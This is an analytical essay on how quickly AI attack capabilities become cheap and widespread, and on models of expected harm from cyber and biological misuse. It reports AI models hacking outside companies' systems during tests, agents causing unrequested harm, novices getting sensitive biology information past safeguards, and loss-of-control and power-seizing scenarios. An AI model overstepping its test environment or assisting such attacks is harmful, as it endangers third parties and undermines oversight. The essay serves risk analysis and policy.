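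A reader who commented on Roodman and Bye's article expected the total cost of open-ended work to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year, because such work involves repeated attempts, software to manage the model, and people to check the results. These costs affect some attackers more than others. A criminal who sends thousands of automated attacks can ignore the failures and pay nobody to check the results, but someone who wants to make a pathogen has to know whether the instructions are right, which may take expensive laboratory work.

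A fixed test can also become a poor guide to future attacks because defenders can improve their systems. A utility can patch its software or disconnect its controls while the benchmark stays the same. In Year 5, an AI agent might complete the original break-in for $1,000 but need $20,000 to break into the improved system. A forecast that correctly predicted the first price would then understate the cost of doing harm.

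### What AI hacking has cost

The few published dollar figures for AI hacking mostly concern narrow tasks. *LLM Agents Can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 exploited 13 of 15 known software flaws when given their public descriptions, but only one without them. With the descriptions, each success cost an average of about $8.80, compared with an estimated $25 for a human expert. In the 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, AI systems that find and patch flaws in open-source software spent an average of about $152 per task.

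These figures come from different tasks, so they don't show a trend. Anthropic's *AI agents find $4.6M in blockchain smart contract exploits* (2025) comes closer to showing one. Smart contracts are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency, so the value of a successful attack is easy to calculate. In a simulation, running GPT-5 on 2,849 contracts cost $3,476 and uncovered two previously unknown flaws that an attacker could have used to steal $3,694. The attack had only just become worthwhile for a criminal who needs to make a profit.

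The same work compared four of Anthropic's own models, released over about six months. The median number of tokens per successful exploit fell by 70%. At a constant price per token, that would make exploits about 11 times cheaper each year, close to Epoch AI's figure for mathematics, science and games. However, four models from one company are a small sample, and smart contracts are unusually short programs. The result makes a rapid fall in the price of hacking more plausible, but it doesn't show that long attacks on infrastructure are getting cheaper at the same rate.

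No comparable series exists for biology. If one did, it would show when AI advice on making a pathogen became affordable, but not when the materials and laboratory work did.

### Does a high cost per attempt last?

The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that AI progress increasingly comes from letting models reason for longer, not from training larger ones. A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over every user, but somebody has to pay for reasoning each time a model does a task. If training costs $100 million and the model does 100 million tasks, training adds $1 to the cost of each. If each task also needs $1,000 of reasoning, that cost per task stays the same however many tasks the model does. Ord concluded that this burden would be large and lasting.

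In Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, Jean-Stanislas Denain agrees with much of this but doubts that the burden lasts, because the cost of reaching a particular capability falls quickly, even if users pay it every time. If the cost fell 13-fold a year, the $1,000 task would cost about $6 after two years. Denain also thinks that Ord had too little data to conclude that reinforcement learning yields poor returns, and that developers have probably made it much more efficient since OpenAI's first reasoning models.

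Costs can stay high at the frontier while every fixed capability gets cheaper, so the two views conflict less than they seem to. Gundlach and colleagues found that running the best available model on a benchmark became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because small improvements often required much more reasoning. They also found that the average cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or rose because evaluators kept switching to better models that used more tokens. The rising cost of testing new models therefore doesn't show that an old capability is still expensive.

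For capability thresholds, Ord's argument bears mainly on the starting price. If new capabilities first appear at ever higher prices, any group with a fixed budget will wait longer to afford them. If the price falls 13-fold a year, a tenfold higher starting price adds about 11 months. But defenders benefit from the extra time only if someone spends enough on testing to find the capability when it first becomes possible. If a break-in first becomes possible at $1 million and the developer never spends more than $10,000 on a test, the developer will discover it about 1.8 years late, when a lone professional can already afford it.

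## How long capabilities take to reach many actors

A lone professional who can pay for a break-in also needs a model that can carry it out and some idea of how to use it. Three lags start when a developer first demonstrates a capability. The availability lag ends when people outside the developer can access it, the adoption lag when many of them use it, and the misuse lag when malicious actors use it well. The lags can end in a different order. For example, a spy agency might misuse a model through a false account long before most companies have found a use for it.

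An access trigger depends mainly on the availability lag, which is also the one that researchers have measured best.

### From the frontier to open weights

Most measurements of this delay use open-weight models, because anyone can download them. In August 2025, Epoch AI compared the best closed models with open models small enough to run on a single gaming chip, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500. The small models performed as well as the best closed models had 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI used GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro (another multiple-choice test), an index that combines several benchmarks, and LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. On GPQA Diamond, for example, OpenAI's o1 scored 75% in December 2024, and EXAONE 4.0, a small open model from the South Korean company LG, scored 74% in July 2025.

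Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concluded that any frontier capability will probably be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. Exam questions and votes are limited evidence for such a broad claim. The estimate is also getting old, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which lists the organisation's findings up to late October 2026, includes no newer figure for consumer hardware. The small models in the 2025 comparison had at most about 33 billion parameters, while Amazon's Ergo, released in December 2026, has about 1.1 trillion. Few people could run Ergo at home, although an attacker could rent the necessary chips.

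For open-weight models of any size, the lag is shorter. Epoch AI measured it for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, using its own index, which combines many benchmarks. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not clearly better. The average lag was four months, compared with three months between 2023 and October 2025. The test was lenient, because an open model counted as having caught up if it came out ahead in as few as 5% of random resamplings of the scores. If the open model had to have the higher estimated score, the lag would be six months. The average difference in scores was 8 points, which is almost seven months of progress at the frontier's rate of about 14 points a year, as reported by Epoch AI. This also supports the longer estimate.

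Another index gives a shorter lag. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that the best open-weight model on 3 December was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days before that. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day afterwards, so a lag measured on release day is the shortest a model will ever have. Measured on release day, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Ergo was 175 days behind.

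For hacking, the lag seems to be somewhat longer. AISI tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, on 70 short hacking tasks. It did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert around 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so open-weight models were catching up. In October, Barry reported a similar lag for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Stewart gives the scores behind that estimate: 160 for GLM-5.3, 162 and 165 for two models from April, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, and 171 for the best closed models. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

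| Who measured the lag, and when | What they compared | How far behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, August 2025 | Models that fit on one gaming chip, on four general measures | 6 to 12 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight model, on many benchmarks combined | 4 months, or 6 with a stricter test |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
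| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity benchmarks combined | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best open-weight model, on a different combined index | 3 months |

Even if the lag stays the same, the capabilities that reach many actors can change greatly. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's 32-step attack, on a small and weakly defended network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both models broke into it in every completed run. If the lag for hacking stays at six or seven months, an open-weight model could match GPT-6 Astra in the first half of 2027.

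### Why equal scores can mislead

Two models with the same benchmark score may not be equally capable. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reports in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on GPQA Diamond, slightly more than Anthropic's Opus 4.8. On PortBench, a private test CAISI wrote in which models rewrite small programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, compared with 60.7% for Opus 4.8 and 80.1% for Mythos Preview. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on its own software test, CAISI found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6.

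One likely reason is that developers tune their models to public benchmarks. Epoch AI suspects that open-weight developers do this more aggressively, which would explain why their models tend to do worse on private tests. Old benchmarks also become too easy. All five models in CAISI's comparison scored at least 95% on each of three mathematics tests, so those tests can't show which is best. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that every benchmark suits models from a particular era and that nobody should use a single set to compare models across several years.

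A model can also be near the frontier on a general index but weak in one field. On Raschka's measure, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind the frontier at its release. But Shen reported that it scored less than half the average of the top US models in the joint British and American hacking assessment that NIST published in July. Stewart reported that when Epoch AI gave six models realistic tasks from its own office, the open-weight ones also struggled, even with well-defined tasks.

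Most of these errors make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. One makes them look further behind, because AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of them, and a determined attacker might.

All the estimates also start from the day a closed model became public, but the developer may have had the same capability internally for months. The gap between feasibility and access starts when the capability is first demonstrated, so the lags in the table omit any time the developer kept the model private.

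### What shortens or lengthens the lag

Distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one, shortens the time capabilities take to reach many actors. It is much cheaper than working out the same methods independently. In January 2025, DeepSeek used answers from its R1 model to train a 32-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had made. The result scored 62% on GPQA Diamond in Epoch AI's data, while Alibaba's ordinary version, only four months older, scored 47%. DeepSeek was copying its own model, but a company can do the same with a model that a competitor offers to the public, if the competitor doesn't notice. Keeping a model internal prevents this, because outsiders can't collect its answers.

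The lag depends on what a few companies decide to publish, though theft could cut it to zero. Alibaba has published the weights of many models but, according to Epoch AI's data, offered some of its strongest, including Qwen3-Max, only as a service. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b two days before it released GPT-5, which scored about 9 points higher on Epoch AI's index, so it could support open models without publishing its best one. If no Chinese company had published its weights, the leading open-weight model on 3 December would probably have been Amazon's Ergo, which Raschka put 177 days behind the frontier, and the lag would have been about six months instead of three.

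Chinese companies make most of the best open-weight models, so American controls on chips could lengthen the lag for everyone. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The controls had a loophole that let Chinese companies use Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes a US rule, in effect since 19 November, that requires licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to chips abroad.

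Longer intervals between releases would increase the average lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier as the last. Suppose a model is three months behind at its release and remains the best open-weight model for six months. By the end it is nine months behind, and its average lag is six months. If it remains the best for a year instead, it ends up 15 months behind, and the average is nine. Other developers would probably shorten that interval by releasing better open-weight models, and Moonshot might lose only some of its access. The rule is too new to have affected any of the measured lags.

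### From availability to use

People may not adopt a model just because it scores well on benchmarks. Cloutier and colleagues write, surely with some exaggeration, that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work when it appeared in January 2025. They contrast it with GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's models profitable. By August 2026, Fireworks, a company that runs open models for its customers, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's service for developers at the end of March. Open-weight models took about a year and a half after R1's release to become serious competitors for coding and agent work.

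Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) lists a large espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in autumn 2025, in which attackers used Anthropic's own model, Claude, to do almost all of the work. By mid-August 2026, suspected Chinese state hackers had reportedly used autonomous AI against several government bodies in an Asian country. Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services, so it has an interest in making the threat sound urgent, but the dates suggest that states can misuse an AI capability before open-weight models have it.

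Ordinary criminals seem slower to use the most advanced capabilities. In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, Sanabria (2026) sees good evidence that attackers use AI to improve phishing messages, copy websites and carry out parts of an attack. He had not seen an increase in attacks through previously unknown flaws. In his view, criminals don't need to look for new flaws because ones that are years old still work. This lag could end quickly if defenders fixed the old flaws, or if AI became able to carry out a whole attack.

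The release of GLM-5.3 is a partial test. The writer Nathan Lambert argued in October that the world would have been more or less "fine" if Mythos's weights had become public in April. He thought GLM-5.3 had reached the same level, and he saw little sign of harm more than a month after its release. Serious flaws then surfaced in widely used software and reported hacks rose, in what people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely keeps his view but is nervous about it, and no longer thinks "fine" is the right word for a period of expensive repairs. The evidence is inconclusive because defenders disclose many flaws themselves, and nobody has shown how many of the October attacks involved GLM-5.3.

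When Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, the fix can become public before users receive it. Lee (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. That is about the most that attackers in RAND's amateur category would spend on one operation. However, the researchers who spent it knew what to look for. Lambert adds that a criminal would still have to get Firefox users to visit a malicious website, so producing the attack code is only one of several steps.

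### Older technologies

By historical standards, all of these lags are extremely short. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies, from steamships and railways to personal computers and the internet, in 166 countries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, but the lag was about four years shorter for each decade later that the technology was invented.

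AI continues that trend, partly because it uses infrastructure that already exists. A railway needs new track in every country, but a model is a file that people can send over the internet and run on existing computers. In later work with Martí Mestieri, Comin found that poor countries had been catching up in how soon they adopted new technologies but falling further behind in how intensively they used them. The arrival of a technology is therefore a poor guide to how much people will use it. But a dangerous capability may cause serious harm even if only a few people use it intensively.

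The political scientist Michael Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) explains why some armed forces copy an innovation and others don't. Copying it may be expensive and may force an organisation to change how it recruits, trains and fights. Aircraft carriers required both money and reorganisation, and few navies learned to use them well. Suicide bombing is cheap, but established groups such as the Provisional IRA never adopted it because it didn't suit the way they were organised, while newer groups found it easier to adopt.

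On this theory, AI hacking should spread quickly among criminals, because commercial customers pay for most of the development and a small gang can rearrange its work around a new tool in weeks. A water utility with fixed procedures and an annual budget can't change that fast, so defenders may adopt AI later than attackers even if both get access on the same day.

Nuclear weapons spread much more slowly. The United States first tested one in 1945, the Soviet Union in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. Eighty years after the first test, only nine states have them. Making enriched uranium or plutonium requires large industrial plants, and treaties, alliances and export controls discouraged many states that could have built weapons. Lack of knowledge was a smaller obstacle. In the 1960s, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked a few young physicists with no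 weapons experience to design a bomb from public information, and they produced a credible design in about three years.

Soviet spies obtained details of the American bomb, but the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and produce plutonium. Training a frontier model has a similar bottleneck, because it depends on chips that very few companies can make. Using a finished model does not, because someone who downloads or steals one has the working product and can copy it almost for free. Hacking takes place mostly in software, so the ability to do it can spread nearly as fast as the models do. Biological weapons are an intermediate case, because a model can supply advice but the attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill.

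### Does having the model mean having the capability?

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much advice from AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. Participants worked alone and had to work out which materials to request. They received safety training and the goal of each task, but no other instructions. The tasks represented the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in.

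Only four participants with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. With so few successes, the study can't rule out a moderate benefit. When the researchers pooled the results of all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 69% of participants with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it. It also helped people get further through the steps of each task, even when they didn't finish. But for genetic engineering it often suggested the wrong sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

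Results for tasks done on a computer are very different. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. With AI, the novices were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone. On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with AI beat experts who had used only the internet. The models often did better alone than with the novices, who didn't always ask the right questions or use the best answers. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

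A beginner with AI can therefore answer questions about laboratory work much better without becoming much better at doing it. Lack of practical skill now seems to limit novice attackers more than lack of information does, and cheaper or more widely available models won't remove that limit on their own. Neither study gave AI to trained biologists, who already have the practical skill and might gain more from expert advice in an unfamiliar speciality. A group with money could also hire a trained biologist or keep practising for longer than eight weeks.

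These results may already be out of date. Zhang and colleagues used models including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. On Epoch AI's index, o3 scored 147, while the best models scored 169 in October 2026, according to Stewart. That difference is almost three times the average gap between open and closed models. A newer model might suggest the right materials more often, or notice mistakes in a photograph of an experiment, but only another trial could show whether beginners would succeed with its help.

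Such trials take longer than a model's capabilities take to spread. Both studies came out in February 2026 but used models from the previous summer. By the time they came out, Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K2.5, which scored slightly higher than o3 in Epoch AI's data. If the trials had found a large danger, nobody could have withdrawn those weights.

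## Whether harm depends on the first user or on the number of users

When a capability spreads from one developer to thousands of people, the expected harm may grow a thousandfold or hardly at all. Total harm grows with the number of users if each can cause a small, separate loss, but later users add little if the first can cause a catastrophe and probably will. Much of the disagreement about thresholds comes from people having different harms in mind.

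### A model of expected harm

Anterola and colleagues offer a way to calculate how much harm an AI model adds. They divide misuse into kinds of attack, such as phishing or ransomware, and estimate the expected yearly harm from each as:

E[H] = N × P × h

The calculation multiplies the number of attempts per year (N) by the chance that an attempt succeeds (P) and the harm from each success (h). The harm that AI adds is the difference between this product with and without the AI model, summed over all kinds of attack. That total is then multiplied by an exposure factor for the release condition, which is 1 if anyone can pay to use the model as a service, less than 1 if access is restricted, and possibly more than 1 if the developer publishes the weights.

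A more capable AI model can increase P or h even if only one person uses it, while wider access mainly increases N. The dispute over triggers is therefore partly about which term will grow most.

Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, including spending on defence. They divide this among ten kinds of attack and estimate how much harm an AI model as capable as Mythos Preview would add if anyone could use it. For ransomware attacks on large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI and 5,000 more with it. If 60% of the extra attempts succeed and each success costs $4 million, the added harm is $12 billion. Across all ten kinds, the added harm is $67.9 billion a year.

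They compare this with the $1 billion in damage that California's AI safety law, SB 53, uses to define a catastrophic risk. To stay below that amount, safeguards would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access (1 ÷ 67.9). To stay below $500 million, they would have to reduce it to about 0.74%.

| Release condition | Assumed exposure factor | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
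| Open weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public service | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public service with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted users only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Developer's internal use | Close to 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

The factor for vetted users depends on the attacker. Amateurs rarely pass identity checks, but a state can pose as a legitimate customer.

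### How reliable is the cyber result?

The numbers are the authors' own starting assumptions, offered only as an illustration. The $500 billion estimate has a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and all the results scale with it. Across that interval alone, the 1.5% could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 7%. The result for vetted users is also fragile, because the added harm would exceed $1 billion if true exposure were a little over three times the assumed level. The paper cites no measurements for the exposure factors. The authors are confident only that the added harm from public access would exceed $1 billion a year.

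Even the success rate of 60% is doubtful. It comes from AISI's simulated company attack, which Mythos Preview completed in six of ten attempts. Anterola and colleagues get 8.4% when they multiply the estimated chances for each step of a similar attack. Using that figure would reduce the estimated harm for the two affected kinds of attack from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.

Other assumptions make the total too low. The calculation applies the higher success rate only to extra attempts. If existing ransomware gangs also used the AI model and succeeded 60% of the time instead of 50%, the added harm from attacks on large companies would be $32 billion instead of $12 billion. And if AI agents can run attacks by themselves, one person could launch far more attempts than the authors assume.

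The comparison with SB 53 is also loose, because the law's $1 billion refers to a single incident. About 73% of the $67.9 billion comes from many small crimes, namely phishing, business fraud, common malware and ransomware attacks on small firms. According to the paper, even an AI model that never completed the simulated company attack would add about $49.9 billion. A $1 billion limit would therefore restrict that weaker model almost as much, to 2% of public exposure, even though it lacks the dangerous capability. This is a reason to keep a separate capability test like the one the paper proposes.

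On these numbers, cyber harm depends mainly on how many people attack, but this is partly because the authors assigned a large share of the $500 billion to common crimes, which they call a modelling choice. The invented break-in at a water utility would count as an attack on critical infrastructure, for which they assume 60 attempts a year without AI. They expect AI to add about one attempt, with a 0.2% chance of causing $3 billion in damage, for an expected harm of about $7 million. If cheap access instead increased attempts 13-fold, the 720 extra attempts would add over $4 billion a year in expected harm at the same success rate.

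### Illustration: how many actors a lower price brings in

No one has measured how many would-be attackers have budgets of each size, so this example is only an illustration. Suppose the number of actors with a budget above B is proportional to B^(−a). If a = 1, ten times as many actors can spend $1,000 as can spend $10,000. If a = 0.5, only about three times as many can. When the cost of an attack falls by a factor of r in a year, the number of actors who can afford it grows by a factor of r^a.

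| Yearly fall in cost | Growth in capable actors if a = 0.5 | Growth if a = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold, Zhu's estimate for the whole market | 1.3-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 5.6-fold, the invented break-in | 2.4-fold | 5.6-fold |
| 13-fold, Epoch AI's average | 3.6-fold | 13-fold |
| 75-fold, Epoch AI's rate for a new capability | 8.7-fold | 75-fold |

Over several years, the value of a greatly affects how many organisations can afford an attack. If ten organisations could afford the invented break-in in Year 1, about 320 could afford it in Year 5 with a = 0.5, and 10,000 could with a = 1. A rule-maker who knew the exact price but not a would not know how many attackers to expect.

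The number of affordable attacks can grow faster than the number of attackers, because as costs fall, those who could already pay for one attack can pay for more. If costs fall 13-fold a year, the rate Stewart reports, the total number of affordable attacks grows at least 13-fold a year, even if the number of capable actors grows only 3.6-fold. Ransomware gangs want as many victims as possible, so a few rich users may do as much damage as many poor ones.

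The formula also has limits, because growth must slow as fewer people are left to gain access, and someone with enough money may still lack the skill, materials or desire to attack.

### The argument from numbers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom presents the best-known version of the argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb by passing an electric current through metal between sheets of glass. Few people would want to destroy a city, but if billions of people could, some would do it. His hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at preventing crime and at coordinating between countries. He regards it as an open question whether the hypothesis is true.

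Applied to a capability that is getting cheaper, the argument has five premises:

1. As the price falls, more people can obtain the capability.
2. In any large population, a small share of people would use it to cause mass harm.
3. That share stays about the same as access widens.
4. Each person acts independently of the others.
5. Police can't stop most attempts, and defences don't improve enough to make up for the growing number of attackers.

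It follows that someone will almost certainly succeed if enough people have the capability for long enough.

The physician John Sotos turned similar reasoning into a formula in *Biotechnology and the Lifetime of Technical Civilizations* (2019). If n people each have a probability p per year of ending civilisation, the chance that it survives y years is (1 − p)^(n × y), and the median survival time is about 0.69 ÷ (n × p) years. Sotos used data on biomedical publications to estimate how many people might gain such power. He calculated a median survival time of decades to centuries, even with optimistic assumptions about people's intentions.

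Suppose that each of 10,000 people (n) has a one-in-a-million chance (p) of causing a catastrophe each year. The yearly risk is then about 1%, and the median survival time is 69 years. If the number of people grows 3.6-fold, the yearly risk rises to 3.5% and the median falls to 19 years. If it grows 13-fold, the risk is 12% and the median is about five years. A small p therefore doesn't ensure that the risk stays low if n can grow quickly.

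In *AI risks from non-state actors*, Chan applies the first premise to AI, writing that several hundred dollars now buys access to models that program better than almost any human, and that small groups or even individuals may gain abilities once limited to states. In a reply published with the essay, Michael O'Hanlon supports the premise about policing, because computers and biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive buildings that make nuclear weapons easier to monitor. Neither says how many people would actually attack, a number required to use Sotos's formula.

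### Do attackers act independently?

The expected number of attacks doesn't depend on whether people act independently, but the chance of at least one attack does. Suppose that 100,000 people each have a one-in-a-million chance of attacking in a given year, so the expected number of attacks is 0.1. If they act independently, the chance of at least one attack is about 10%. If they belong to groups of ten whose members always attack together, the chance is only 1%, but ten attacks then happen at once. Imitation has a similar effect. Grouped attacks may be worse if a country can absorb the harm once but not ten times.

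Attackers who rely on the same tool are also not independent of one another. The tool's developer can stop everyone who uses a technique by blocking it, and a newly published bypass can help all of them on the same day.

Kinds of attack can depend on one another too. Anterola and colleagues add them up separately, although they acknowledge that stolen passwords can lead to ransomware. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note that simpler models of cyber risk often treat factors as independent or only weakly related. They discuss Bayesian networks as an alternative. These are diagrams of causes and effects, and they can show that a later step is possible only if an earlier one succeeds. However, they require many more expert estimates, and experts find it hard to give well-calibrated ones.

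### Does intent stay the same?

The people who gain access late may differ from those who had it early. Members of a state hacking team have superiors, jobs to lose and targets chosen for them. Someone who attacks out of anger may never save $1 million to do it but might spend $1,000 in an evening. In that case, p rises as the price falls. But p could also fall, because the people most determined to do harm may find the money first, and those who gain access later may be less committed.

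A falling price also makes more attacks profitable for criminals who want money, so it increases both the number who can attack and the share who want to.

Newcomers also tend to be less skilled. For attacks that use previously unknown flaws against well-defended organisations, Anterola and colleagues assume that existing attackers succeed 20% of the time and newcomers with AI only 1%. If newcomers doubled the number of attempts, successes would then rise by just 5%. These success rates are also priors, but they show how a large rise in users could produce a small rise in harm.

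In another reply to Chan, Qi Haotian argues that the worst risks come from combinations of factors, for example when an AI tool for biological design becomes available where laboratories have weak oversight. If so, the same number of users may be much more dangerous in one country than in another, and no single value of p applies to every country.

### Does defence stand still?

Defence would have to improve very quickly to offset fast growth in attackers. If attempts grow 13-fold in a year, defenders have to prevent about 92% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded to keep the number of successes constant. If attempts grow 3.6-fold, they have to prevent 72%.

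Anterola and colleagues assume that AI gives defenders no help, and they accept that this makes their total too high. When they recalculate it assuming that AI defences prevent 25% of the harm from common crimes, the total falls from $67.9 billion to $55.5 billion. If the defences prevent 75%, it falls to $30.7 billion. If AI defences stopped these crimes completely, the remaining attacks would still add about $18 billion.

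Epoch AI (2026) measured a rise in disclosed flaws, which suggests that defenders have made progress in 2026. Fixing a flaw protects against every attacker who would have used it, so one patch can offset a large increase in users.

Defenders can also learn from the first attack. A company that loses money to a new kind of fraud can warn others, which lowers later criminals' chance of success. This makes waiting for wider access less dangerous when early losses are limited, but it doesn't help if the first successful attack is a catastrophe.

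### When the first user matters most

The number of users can matter even when a single success would be catastrophic, though supporters of a feasibility trigger sometimes argue otherwise. If each user is very unlikely to succeed, a second user nearly doubles the risk. More severe harm mainly lowers the number of users society can tolerate. Suppose society accepts a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe. It can tolerate about 10,000 users who each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing one that year, or ten users who each have a one-in-a-thousand chance. If each user has a 2% chance, even one is too many. An access trigger set at ten actors would in practice be close to a feasibility trigger.

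Harm depends mostly on the first user when that user is likely to succeed and has a reason to act. A state preparing for war might be such a user. Bostrom describes a world in which a country could safely destroy its rivals' weapons in a first strike, so a few powerful governments would be enough to cause a disaster. A developer might also be a dangerous first user if it used automated AI research to gain power over everyone else.

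In other cases, nobody has to choose to cause harm. Bostrom's example is a physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the world, so the danger begins with the discovery. In the Hugging Face incident, which was much milder, AI agents caused harm that no user had requested. Anthropic's models also broke into outside companies' systems several times during tests, although Epoch AI notes that, according to Anthropic, they did so without finding or exploiting complex flaws.

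Anthropic believes those incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. It adds that Claude should behave appropriately even when other protections fail. Before release, this risk depends on the number of agents and how long they run, not on the number of outside customers. After release, every new deployment is another opportunity for a badly behaved model to cause harm.

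### Why biology has no number

Anterola and colleagues tried to apply their formula to biological weapons and concluded that they had too little evidence for any estimate. For cyberattacks, they can compare their assumptions with records of breaches and simulated attacks. For sophisticated biological attacks, there are effectively no modern cases, nobody has measured the chance of completing one, and any death toll is hypothetical. Experts can estimate these values, but nobody can check the estimates against data.

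Trials of AI assistance haven't filled this gap. A 2024 RAND exercise found no statistically significant difference between attack plans teams made with and without AI. In Anthropic's trials with experts, Opus 4 improved scores on laboratory plans 1.82-fold and Opus 4.5 1.97-fold, but Anthropic judged the later Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. The samples were small and no confidence intervals were published, so these differences may be random.

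The paper divides a biological attack into six stages, from choosing a pathogen to avoiding detection. It argues that the practical stages, such as obtaining materials and delivering the pathogen, limit the effect of better advice. They do limit how much advice raises the absolute chance of success, but they don't limit the relative increase. Suppose a novice has a 50% chance at each of two stages that depend on information and a 10% chance at each of three practical ones. The chance of completing all five is 1 in 4,000, and perfect advice on the first two would raise it to 1 in 1,000. If 100 novices tried every year, the expected wait for a success would fall from 40 years to 10.

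The practical stages may also be easier than such a calculation suggests, because an attacker can try different routes. If there are three separate ways of obtaining a pathogen, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is about 27%. Anterola and colleagues also expect these stages to become easier as AI controls more laboratory equipment and guides people through experiments.

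In biology, therefore, one success could cause a catastrophe, but the chance of success depends heavily on skill. The number of people who can afford a chatbot is a poor measure of n. The number who could complete the laboratory work with its help would be a much better one. A small increase in that group could matter more than millions of new users without laboratory skills.

### Comparing types of risk

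Automated AI research doesn't fit the formula either. Anterola and colleagues consider it too unprecedented to model as a series of attacks and propose measuring whether AI progress speeds up compared with past trends. Faster progress could worsen every other risk by leaving defenders less time to prepare.

| Type of risk | What the first user could do | What more users would add | What matters most |
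|---|---|---|---|
| Common cybercrime | Usually cause limited losses, though a large gang can attack many victims | More attempts and more victims | Number of attempts |
| Attacks on infrastructure | Cause very large damage, if a capable state or gang wants to | More attempts, many by less skilled attackers | The first user if it is hostile, otherwise the number of users |
| Biological weapons | Possibly start a pandemic | More chances of a first success, mainly from people with laboratory skills | Number of skilled users, with very few tolerable |
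| Automated AI research | Gain a large lead and speed up other dangers | Competition between developers, with less time for safety | The first developer |
| Loss of control | Run a system that causes harm without instructions | More copies and deployments, each of which could go wrong | The first system, then the number of copies |

Cyber risk should be split into two categories, common attacks such as phishing and rare disasters such as a major attack on a power company. If a regulator limited only the total expected harm per year, a large reduction in phishing could offset a greater chance of a disaster. A separate limit for each category would prevent that.

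### What has happened since Fable 5's release?

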